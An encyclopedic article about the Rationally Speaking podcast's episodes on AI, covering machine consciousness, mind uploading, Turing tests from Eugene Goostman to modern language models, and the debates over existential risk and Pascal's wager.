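# Advanced AI and AI risk on the Rationally Speaking podcast

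## The podcast and its episodes on artificial intelligence

*Rationally Speaking* was an American podcast about reasoning, science and philosophy. It ran for 263 episodes, from early 2010 to December 2021, most of them interviews with a single guest. Julia Galef, a writer on human judgment, hosted it throughout, and Massimo Pigliucci, a philosophy professor, co-hosted until 2015. Artificial intelligence was a minor subject on the show, but a handful of episodes took up questions that have since become much more pressing: whether a machine could have a mind, how seriously to take an unlikely catastrophe, how fast AI was advancing, and whether talk of a race between the United States and China made sense.

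### Hosts and history

The show came out of the skeptics' movement, a loose network of groups that investigate pseudoscience and claims of the paranormal. One of them, New York City Skeptics, sponsored it, and Benny Pollak produced it in his Greenwich Village studio, according to Rationally Speaking's *About the podcast*. The founders described their territory as the "borderlands between reason and nonsense", a phrase that still appears in Winamp's *Rationally Speaking Podcast*, which lists and describes all 263 episodes. The first episodes lasted about half an hour and covered topics such as string theory, evolutionary psychology and creationism. The two hosts often talked without a guest or answered listeners' questions. About once a year, they recorded in front of an audience at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism.

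Pigliucci's last episode as co-host was number 132, recorded live in April 2015. He left to work on other projects, and Galef then hosted and produced the show alone. Nearly every episode had a guest, and most ran about fifty minutes. She spent less time on debunking and more on questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether deworming pills reduce poverty or whether countries should open their borders.

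Episode 244 came out on November 25, 2019, according to Rationally Speaking's *Intellectual honesty, cryptocurrency, & more*, and the show then stopped for almost a year, until November 9, 2020. The final episode, an interview with the economist Michael Faye about giving cash to poor people, appeared on December 23, 2021. The show does not appear to have returned since. Its home page still listed the Faye interview as the latest episode in March 2026, and another episode list, *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast*, had nothing newer in June 2026. The show therefore ended eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and all of its guests' comments on AI date from before most people had used a chatbot of that kind.

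### How Galef interviewed

In Wiblin's *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (2017), an interview for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Galef said she chose guests whose work seemed interesting and deserved more attention, but that her underlying purpose was to promote a way of handling evidence. She most wanted to ask what counts as good evidence in the guest's field and how confident anyone could be about the topic. On the show's home page, she gives two more of her favorite questions: what the guest has changed their mind about, and what they think are the strongest arguments against their own view.

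Much of this involves looking for what she calls a crux, a belief that supports another belief, so that giving up the first would mean giving up the second. Her example is a person who thinks it is fine to eat animals because animals cannot suffer. (Galef does not think this herself.) If that person became convinced that animals do suffer, their view about eating them would change too. When two people's opposing views both depend on the same point, and they disagree about that point, it is a "double crux", and settling it would settle the larger dispute. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that Galef co-founded in 2012, taught a formal exercise for finding double cruxes.

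In her own, looser version, Galef asked people to lay out their models of a question and find where the models diverged, without any pressure to agree. She suspected that this worked better than trying to change someone's mind, even when changing minds was the goal, because people who set out to persuade tend to miss why the other person disagrees.

Wiblin was skeptical of the double crux. He suggested that people's views grow out of a great many small experiences, just as a painting is made of many brushstrokes, none of which makes the picture by itself. Galef conceded much of this. She said a single double crux is pretty rare, and that a good conversation more often turns up three or four beliefs, each of which would make somebody less confident if it changed.

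Galef gave the example of a dinner she had hosted to discuss whether technology companies' hold on people's attention is a serious threat. One crux was factual, as Galef was not convinced by the data linking heavy app use to depression and anxiety, and said she would take the problem much more seriously if the data were solid. Another crux was philosophical. Galef was unwilling to claim that an app hurts people who know how it affects them and still want to use it as much as they do. Her opponent thought such people's endorsement was worth little because they could no longer picture life without the technology.

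When Wiblin asked her about the project behind the dinners, her first example of a question that deserved this treatment was whether superintelligent AI is on the horizon and how likely the outcome is to be good. She grouped it with San Francisco's housing crisis and mass incarceration as a subject on which thoughtful people have different models. She contrasted all three with the question of whether astrology is real, which is notable because her show began among debunkers.

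### The communities behind the guest list

Galef had conceived the dinners and was running them part-time as a contractor for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization with close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Many of its members came to regard AI as one of the most important problems to work on. The movement overlaps with the rationality community, whose members study common errors in thinking and try to correct their own.

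Galef had ties to both. According to the EA Forum's entry on her, 80,000 Hours, itself an effective altruist organization, has cited her as an example of a highly successful career in advocating better institutional decisions. *Julia Galef*, a short biography from her publisher, Penguin Random House, lists her as an adviser to OpenAI.

These ties probably explain the choice of guests on AI better than a plan to cover the field would. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, appeared in 2014, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, appeared in 2017. Wiblin appeared in 2019, a year and a half after he interviewed Galef. Three more guests worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects.

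### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A collapse from which civilization never recovered would count, even if millions of people survived it. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk in London, the philosopher Toby Ord described humanity as a species that could survive for billions of years but has recently gained the power to destroy itself and all its potential.

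Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through misuse, by accident, or because its goals conflict with ours. Even a terrible catastrophe would not be existential if humanity eventually recovered from it.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. It most directly addresses conflicts between the system's goals and theirs. It does much less to prevent misuse, since a system that does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to build a weapon.

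### The episodes

Eleven episodes deal directly with these subjects. The dates for episodes 215, 230, 231 and 262 come from the show itself. The other dates come from Winamp and are sometimes a day later than the show's.

| No. | Date | Guest | Subject | AI named in the description? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | October 27, 2013 | Gerard O'Brien, philosopher | Whether the mind is a kind of computer | No |
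| 113 | July 27, 2014 | None (Galef and Pigliucci) | The Turing test and machine consciousness | Yes |
| 169 | October 2, 2016 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, mathematician | Humanity's far future | No |
| 190 | August 6, 2017 | Amanda Askell, philosopher | Pascal's wager and other unlikely, high-stakes risks | No |
| 215 | August 19, 2018 | Anders Sandberg, Future of Humanity Institute | Why to think about the long-term future | No |
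| 220 | October 28, 2018 | Peter Eckersley, expert in law and computer science | Privacy, and recent progress in AI | Yes |
| 226 | February 5, 2019 | Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours | Careers that do the most good | No |
| 230 | April 1, 2019 | Kelsey Piper, journalist | Reporting on what matters in the long run | Yes |
| 231 | April 15, 2019 | Helen Toner, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | China and AI | Yes |
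| 240 | September 17, 2019 | David Manheim, decision theorist | Goodhart's law | Yes |
| 262 | December 10, 2021 | Toby Ord, philosopher | Existential risk | Yes |

Six of the 263 episode descriptions mention AI by name. Going by the descriptions, only two episodes are entirely about AI: number 113, on a chatbot that had supposedly passed the Turing test by getting judges to mistake it for a person, and the interview with Toner, *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019). The conversation with Eckersley turned to AI after a long discussion of privacy. The Piper episode, *Big picture journalism* (2019), covered the reasons people disagree about AI risk, but also her predictions for 2018 and the merits of reading articles one strongly disagrees with. Manheim discussed AI as one of several fields in which Goodhart's law applies (a measure that is made a target stops being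 a good measure). The Ord interview, *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), discussed AI alongside climate change and pandemics.

The count could miss some discussions of AI, because each description is only a few sentences long and the subject may well have come up in passing in other episodes. In October 2017, for instance, Galef asked the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith which emerging technology would pose the most risk to the world.

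The other five episodes are in the table because of the arguments they cover. O'Brien discussed uploading, which means running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Cotton-Barratt, Askell, Sandberg and Wiblin all dealt in some way with how much weight to give remote or improbable disasters, and the case for working on AI risk depends heavily on the answer.

No episode description mentions AI in the podcast's first four and a half years. The closest the show came was the O'Brien interview in October 2013. The only earlier episodes on related subjects were one on transhumanism (number 17, September 2010), which asked whether re-engineering human beings with technology is realistic or desirable, and one on the argument that we live in a computer simulation (number 59, April 2012). The description of episode 34 (May 2011) mentions Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for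 predicting a "Singularity", a point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours and transforms the world. However, it mentions him as an example of a celebrity who may do damage, because he had written a book with a homeopath.

Four of the six episode descriptions that name AI fall within eleven months, between October 2018 and September 2019. Of the nineteen episodes after the break, only Ord's has a description that mentions AI.

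Both episodes from Pigliucci's time are about what it would take for a computer to think or be conscious, while the nine that Galef hosted alone are about the consequences of AI and what to do about them. The change of hosts probably contributed to this shift, though the interests of the people around Galef were moving in the same direction.

Galef wrote that she sometimes interviewed several people with different perspectives to triangulate her way to the truth. She did this in 2020 on whether Baby Boomers are to blame for Millennials' troubles, but never on AI, which is a weakness of these interviews. Each episode has one guest or none, and no episode description mentions a guest arguing that worries about AI risk are mistaken. Any opposing case had to come from the host's questions or from a guest willing to present it fairly.

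### Guests who came to talk about something else

Several people known for their views on AI appeared on the show to discuss other work. In May 2015 (episode 135), the economist Robin Hanson argued that most human behavior is signaling, and that our choices about schooling, shopping and medical care evolved largely to shape what other people think of us. A year later he published *The Age of Em*, about what the economy and society would look like if mind uploading worked, but he did not return for a second interview.

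The physicist Max Tegmark appeared in February 2014 (episode 101) to defend the hypothesis that the universe is made of mathematics, and the hosts asked how anyone could test it. Later that year he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Brian Christian and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths appeared in June 2016 (episode 161) to talk about applying computer science algorithms to everyday decisions, such as which apartment to rent. Christian's book on AI, *The Alignment Problem*, came out four years later.

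Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, was a guest twice. His first episode (number 143, September 2015) was about whether rational people can disagree at all, which is more relevant here than the topic of his second, vote trading. Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

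Experts do not behave this way about AI or most other subjects. Either they start from different priors, they fall short of the theorem's standard of reasoning, or they don't really know what the others think. Aaronson and Galef discussed how to reconcile the theorem with ordinary disagreement, and why anyone should favor a belief just because it is their own.

Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was an early guest, in episode 38, *Evidence-based philanthropy* (2011). The episode description covers whether large charities can be efficient, whether microfinance lives up to its claims, and whether anyone can judge a charity objectively. It does not mention AI. Karnofsky later helped run Open Philanthropy, and was doing so when Galef had a contract with it in 2017. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he has since joined the AI company Anthropic, where he works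 on its Responsible Scaling Policy and on preparing for highly advanced AI.

Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were never guests on the podcast. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote a standard AI textbook and later a book on keeping AI under human control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide readership, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the problem since well before the show began.

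## Whether a machine could think or be conscious

The hosts were interested in what minds are made of well before they discussed any particular machine. In July 2010, in episode 12, on thought experiments, they discussed the philosopher David Chalmers's "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. Chalmers argues that because such a creature is conceivable, the physical facts alone cannot explain why anyone has experiences. Whoever wrote the episode's description, which Winamp carries, was unimpressed and called the zombie an "(admittedly ingenious) little story". But rejecting zombies doesn't settle whether a computer could be conscious, because people who agree that consciousness is entirely physical can still disagree about whether silicon could produce it.

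None of the first 72 episode descriptions mentions uploading, and the transhumanism episode was closer to bioethics. Its description contrasts groups such as Humanity+, which want to make people smarter and extend their lives, with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who feared that people might lose some essential human quality in the process.

The episode on the simulation argument bears on whether a machine could be conscious. According to Winamp, the guest, philosopher David Kyle Johnson, discussed the case for a roughly 20% chance that we live in a computer simulation. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper, the best-known version of the argument, explicitly assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Without that assumption the argument fails, because we are conscious and so could not be programs.

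### The mind as a computation

The show addressed this assumption directly in October 2013, when Gerard O'Brien of the University of Adelaide came on to discuss whether the mind is a kind of computer. The episode, *The computational theory of mind* (2013), also covered what the theory implies for consciousness, intelligence and uploading.

In its classic form, which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed from the 1960s on, the theory holds that thinking is the manipulation of internal symbols according to rules. The rules depend only on the form of the symbols, but they can still yield conclusions that fit what the symbols mean. A machine that stores "P or Q" and "not P" can write down "Q" without knowing what either letter stands for, and if the first two statements are true, "Q" will be too. This was an attractive answer to an old puzzle about how matter could reason.

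If the theory is correct, a machine that follows the right rules is intelligent, whatever it is made of. The implications for consciousness are much less clear, since nothing in the rules explains why following them should feel like anything.

O'Brien had set out his own, unusual answer with his colleague Jon Opie in *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999), fourteen years before the episode. They held that the brain computes like a neural network, through patterns of activity across many connected units, rather than by manipulating symbols. According to most computational theories of consciousness, information becomes conscious because of what the brain does with it, such as making it available for speech and planning. O'Brien and Opie attributed consciousness instead to the physical form the information takes. In their view, each element of experience is a stable pattern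 of activity in a network, while information stored only in the strengths of the connections stays unconscious.

An ordinary digital computer that simulates a neural network calculates numbers describing the network's pattern of activity, but the pattern itself need not exist in the computer's circuits. So someone who accepts O'Brien and Opie's theory can believe that the mind computes and still doubt that a digital upload of a brain would feel anything. That doubt might not apply to a machine built from physical artificial neurons.

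### The argument for uploading

The usual argument for uploading is short:

1. A person's mind is a computation that the brain carries out.
2. The same computation can run on different hardware.
3. Therefore, a person's mind could run on different hardware, such as a digital computer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is hard to dispute for ordinary computations, since an abacus and a phone can both compute the same sum. However, uploading a particular person also requires that a scan capture enough of their brain and that the result be that person, not just someone very like them.

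Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a later guest on the show, examined the scanning problem in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). In one approach they considered, technicians would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, image each slice, and use software to reconstruct the neurons and their connections, which a computer would then simulate. This would require good models of the brain's parts, but not a theory of how the whole mind works. The difficulty depends heavily on whether a map of the connections is nearly enough or the software has to track detail as fine as individual molecules. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a connection map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

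Pigliucci mainly objected to the first premise. In *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis*, a 2014 chapter, he compared consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical reaction in a leaf without making any sugar. If consciousness is also a biological process that depends on particular materials, a perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious. John Searle had similarly observed in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

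The descriptions of the O'Brien episode and the later one on the Turing test don't give Galef's position on this. Defenders of uploading usually reply that some things survive simulation. A simulated calculator really does add, and a simulated chess player can really beat you. The photosynthesis comparison therefore works only if consciousness is more like sugar than like addition, which is the point in dispute. It seems right that the analogy cannot refute uploading on its own, but the analogy does show that the first premise needs an argument.

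Chalmers offered a thought experiment about machine consciousness in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, and then replace another, until no neurons are left. Your behavior never changes. If you end up without consciousness, either it vanished abruptly when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while you sincerely insisted that everything felt normal. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that consciousness would survive.

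Someone who sides with Pigliucci must either deny that a chip could ever do everything a neuron does or accept that a person might be badly wrong about their own experience. The second option is hard to believe. Whether a chip can do everything a neuron does is a question for neuroscience, and the thought experiment assumes that it can.

In Galef's later terms, the crux is whether consciousness depends only on how a system is organized or also on what it is made of. No experiment has settled this, partly because a perfect simulation would claim to be conscious either way.

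Pigliucci also raised an objection about identity. If the scan leaves your brain intact, there will be one person in your body and another on the computer, and it is hard to see why you should expect to wake up as the second. Destroying the brain during the scan doesn't help, and Pigliucci thought uploading this way would amount to an expensive form of suicide. These doubts matter much more to anyone hoping to live forever than to the kind of economic forecast that Robin Hanson went on to write, since a copy could do the original's job whether or not it was conscious or the same person.

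### Eugene Goostman and the imitation game

In the summer of 2014, the hosts argued about reports that a chatbot had passed the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly set it aside. In a passage quoted in RPI's *The Turing Test*, a set of lecture slides, he said that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in writing, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people know, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human.

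Turing also predicted that by the end of the century computers would fool people at least 30% of the time, as GBH's *Do Feelings Compute* (2014) explained. More exactly, he expected an average interrogator to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He did not call this a passing grade, but people often treat it as one, as did an account of the contest in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

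The contest took place at the University of Reading on June 7, 2014. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), 30 judges held five-minute typed conversations with humans and machines, and a machine would pass if it fooled them more than 30% of the time. One of the five chatbots, Eugene Goostman, fooled ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, and the organizer, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed.

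A single judge's guess decided the outcome, since nine judges would have made exactly 30%. With only 30 judges, the chatbot's true success rate could easily have been between 20% and 50%.

Goostman's character, a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, helped the program a great deal. New East Digital Archive's *Man vs machine* (2014), in which the programmer Vladimir Veselov answered the critics, describes a boy who loves Eminem, hates Britney Spears and has a pet guinea pig. A judge could attribute odd grammar to his being Ukrainian and ignorance to his age. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on Harvard's blog network, criticized these built-in excuses and compared the program's tricks to those of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions.

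The illusion broke down under a little questioning. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson described asking the chatbot how many legs a camel has. It could not answer, and he pointed out that he had known this at 13.

The hosts were skeptical too. According to Winamp's listing for their July 2014 episode, media outlets had "breathlessly reported" the result, and Galef and Pigliucci took a critical look at both Goostman and the test as a standard for consciousness. They also debated what it would mean for an AI to be conscious and how anyone could tell.

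### Imitation, intelligence and experience

The same description calls the Turing test the "gold standard criterion" for whether an AI is conscious. Turing proposed it as a substitute for asking whether machines think, not as a test of consciousness. People can easily confuse three things that a machine might show by passing: that it can imitate a person, that it is intelligent, and that it has experiences.

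Passing the Turing test is direct evidence only of imitation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line in the list. The list would be too long for anyone to build the machine, but it would pass the test, and Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Failing is weak evidence of stupidity, because a very capable machine might reveal itself by doing arithmetic too well. Turing anticipated this, and in his sample conversation the respondent takes about 30 seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong.

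Conversation can still be evidence of intelligence. Block's machine is impossible in practice, and a real system that could handle hours of difficult, unpredictable questions would have to be doing something clever. The Reading contest was poor evidence mainly because five minutes of chat with a supposed child demands little.

Whether a machine could have experiences is harder to settle. Turing considered an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard you could never be sure that another person thinks, since you cannot be that person, and that we get by on the polite convention that everyone does. But we have other reasons to assume that people think, since they have brains like ours and nobody designed them to win an imitation game.

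Galef discussed consciousness again in October 2019 (episode 242) with the philosopher Keith Frankish, who argued that subjective experience is a trick of the mind, a view called illusionism. If he is right, the question about a machine is whether it has the mechanisms that make people believe they have subjective experience, rather than whether it has some extra inner quality. Researchers could at least in principle investigate whether those mechanisms are present.

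### Turing tests of language models

Modern chatbots have done far better than Goostman. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a controlled experiment with 284 participants, drawn from students at the university and people recruited online. In each round, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

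Jones and Bergen told some of the models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. This result is much stronger than Goostman's. The experiment also used ELIZA as a proper baseline, and it fooled nearly a quarter of judges with methods from the 1960s.

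A second study from 2025 found the opposite. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit on the conversations. All but one of their participants correctly identified the machine. But they tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, so the results may differ because of the model as well as the rules. Both models are now well out of date, and neither study is much evidence of how today's best models would do in a long conversation.

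The doubts about Goostman's result don't apply to GPT-4.5, which won by a wide margin and without posing as a child writing in a foreign language. But some of the doubts about the test itself still apply. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more intelligent, which suggests that the test largely measures how well a machine plays a part. The result also depends on the judges' skill. Many made small talk, but the most accurate judges were those who said something bizarre or tried the tricks people use to get around a chatbot's instructions. There are now much better ways to find out whether a model is intelligent, such as giving it difficult work.

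Doubt about machine consciousness is as strong as it was in 2014. If anything, conversation is now worse evidence of it, because language models learn from so much human writing about feelings that they can describe an inner life convincingly whether or not they have one.

Some researchers therefore look at how a system works instead of what it says. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators of consciousness, such as having a model of one's own attention, based on scientific theories. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their working hypothesis was that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which is essentially the premise Pigliucci rejected. Its serious critics still include the neuroscientist Anil Seth,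 who argued in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, a system could have every indicator on the list without being conscious.

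## Whether to act on unlikely disasters and the far future

An AI system could cause a disaster without being conscious, so doubts about machine consciousness don't settle whether anyone should work on AI risk. On the show, that question usually came up as part of a broader one about how much people should do about catastrophes that may never happen, or for people who don't exist yet. Galef discussed the broader question with five guests between 2016 and 2021.

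### Predicting and steering the future

Owen Cotton-Barratt's October 2016 episode dealt with the objections that speculating about the far future may be pointless, because forecasters have a poor record, and that people alive now arguably ought to come first.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, the guest in episode 145, had produced some of the best evidence for the first objection. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described volunteers who forecast world events remarkably well, but mostly on questions settled within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts five years ahead were close to chance. A 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues was slightly more encouraging. They checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes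 to borders.

Episode 214 was about Metaculus, a site that the physicist Anthony Aguirre created to collect forecasts about science and technology, such as whether SpaceX will land on Mars by 2030. According to Winamp, he and Galef discussed how to measure the site's accuracy. One common measure is calibration. If forecasters are well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. This measure works poorly for existential risks, because nobody would be alive to score a correct prediction of extinction, and checking a forecast of one in a thousand would take thousands of similar cases.

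Cotton-Barratt gave a partial answer in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), arguing that uncertainty about when a risk will arrive is a reason to start early. If the risk arrives soon, only people working now can help, whereas a later arrival would give many others, who will probably know more than we do, time to work on it. The argument doesn't require a predicted date, but it does assume that an early arrival is reasonably likely and that early work is useful. The second assumption is doubtful when nobody knows what the dangerous technology will look like.

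Rationally Speaking's *The long-term future of humanity* (2018) describes Anders Sandberg's interview as covering "the common objection that we can't predict or steer the future". Defenders of long-term work usually reply that extinction is an exception. Nobody can predict how a tax reform will affect the year 3000, but if humanity dies out in 2100, there will be no people in 3000. Preventing extinction therefore has at least one lasting effect we can be sure of.

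That seems right, but you still have to know what will lower the risk this century, and well-meant efforts can backfire. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what AI might do, and the company went on to speed up the race to build it.

Sandberg and Galef also discussed whether people care if humanity dies out. The philosopher Derek Parfit had asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 80% dying in the smaller catastrophe. Fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with Parfit. When the researchers told people that survivors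 would go on to build an extremely good future, about three-quarters agreed. So most people seem to care about the long-run future, but they rarely think about it unprompted.

### Present people and economic growth

Extinction would kill everyone alive today, so the objection that present people should come first is weaker than it looks. Rationally Speaking (2021) links to an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman on the "common-sense case" for work on existential risk, which came up when Toby Ord was on the show. The basic calculation is easy to reproduce. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, and cutting the chance that they all die from 1% to 0.99% is worth $330 billion. The $3.3 quadrillion figure is far more money than the country has, so it shouldn't be taken literally.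 But even if it is 100 times too high, the calculation would justify spending billions of dollars, counting only Americans alive today.

Future people matter much more to the case Rob Wiblin discussed in 2019, that reducing risk is a better way to help the future than increasing economic growth. 80,000 Hours specifies in its notes on the interview that he meant targeted work on catastrophic risks, and says that historical precedents and the cooling of the universe also came up.

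Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Faster growth might bring a rich and healthy society ten years sooner, which adds about ten good years. If humanity could last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds, on average, 1% of that, or ten million years.

The conclusion depends heavily on how long the future will probably be. If it were only a thousand years, one percentage point would be worth ten years, and growth would be a serious alternative. The economist Tyler Cowen, who argued in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) for putting sustained growth near the top of our priorities, was much less optimistic than Bostrom about how far humanity would reach. *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded about four months before Wiblin's interview with Galef, included a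 discussion of why we won't leave the galaxy.

Growth could also change the risk. It brings dangerous technologies sooner, but richer societies tend to spend more on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner modeled both effects and found that faster growth could lower the total risk by shortening a dangerous period for humanity. If so, Wiblin's comparison would be less one-sided than it appears from Bostrom's numbers.

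### Why Pascal's wager is hard to rebut

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous number of future lives can look like a trick. Galef discussed this in August 2017 with Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Askell is not religious, but argued that Pascal's wager is much harder to rebut than most people think.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* counts four separate arguments in the relevant section of Blaise Pascal's *Pensées*, of which the third is the famous one. Its formal version, which the forum thread *What reason is there not to accept Pascal's Wager* reproduces, assigns a value to each outcome:

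| Choice | If there is a God | If there is no God |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wagering for God | ∞ | a |
| Wagering against God | b | c |

The letters a, b and c can stand for any finite numbers. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the probability that God exists is p, wagering for God has an expected value of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a, which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value. So if you ought to maximize expected value, you ought to wager for God.

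Most people's first reply to Pascal's wager is that there could be many gods, including one who punishes Christians. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the EA Forum, calls this one of the argument's two major flaws. But the possible gods cancel out only if a god who rewards belief is exactly as likely as one who punishes it. If you think the first is even slightly more likely, then believing and not believing each have some chance of an infinite reward, and a natural way to choose between them is to take the better chance.

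In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out a more technical problem with the argument. You could toss a coin and wager for God only if it came up heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss is worth as much as wagering outright. Opening a beer is worth as much too, since there is some chance that you will end up believing in God afterward. The argument as stated is therefore invalid, but the same repair restores it by adding the premise that when several options have infinite value, you should choose the one most likely to bring the reward.

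### When the payoff grows

The problem also arises when the stakes are finite. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion lives has an expected value of 8,000 lives, so someone who maximizes expected value will prefer it to saving 5,000 people for certain. Many people can accept that choice, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

Imagine that a stranger asks for your savings and promises to use secret powers to save 8 billion lives. You put the chance that this is true at one in a million. When you hesitate, the stranger promises to save a thousand times as many lives. You find this a hundred times less believable, and the stranger keeps raising the number.

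| Lives promised | Your probability | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 8 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 80,000 |
| 8 quadrillion | 1 in 10 billion | 800,000 |
| 8 quintillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 8 million |

The offer gets less believable at every step, but its expected value grows tenfold, so it eventually outweighs any good you could do for certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. It arises whenever the promised reward grows faster than your estimate of its probability falls.

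The description of Askell's episode mentions three possible solutions. One is to round very low probabilities down to zero. In the 18th century, the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day. But small risks add up. The chance of dying on a single ten-mile drive in the United States is around one in ten million, so a person who followed Buffon would see no reason to wear a seat belt, yet about one American in a hundred eventually dies in a crash. Whether a danger falls below the cutoff also depends on how you describe it, because you can divide any risk into pieces small enough to ignore.

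Another response is to discount a risk because nobody can measure it. Holden Karnofsky defended a version of this in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), published the same year he appeared on the show. He argued that people should combine any rough estimate of a project's benefits with what they already believed about how much good such projects usually do, and give the estimate less weight the rougher it is.

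Suppose your prior belief about a project's value is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone gives you an estimate of X with a standard error also equal to X, so bigger claims are less certain. The correct combined estimate is X / (1 + X²), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Extravagant promises therefore count for less than modest ones, as they should in the mugger's case. However, this result depends on the bell curve, which gives projects of extraordinary value almost no probability. If a few projects really are thousands of times better than the rest, using the formula will lead you to wrongly dismiss them.

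Askell was wary of penalizing projects for poor evidence. In *The Moral Value of Information*, a 2017 talk, she argued that if two projects have the same expected value, there is often more reason to fund the less studied one, because you will learn more from it. This is a good argument for funding research and small trials, but a weaker one for spending everything on a speculative project.

The last response is to suspect a scam. A swindler can promise a trillion lives as easily as a thousand, so a huge promise is itself some evidence of fraud. Robin Hanson proposed a related principle, that the chance you can decide the fate of a huge number of people should shrink in proportion to that number, because very few people can be in such a position. This would keep the expected value in the table from growing. But Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that a person who followed the principle strictly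 would have to keep disbelieving in the stranger's powers even after seeing overwhelming evidence of them.

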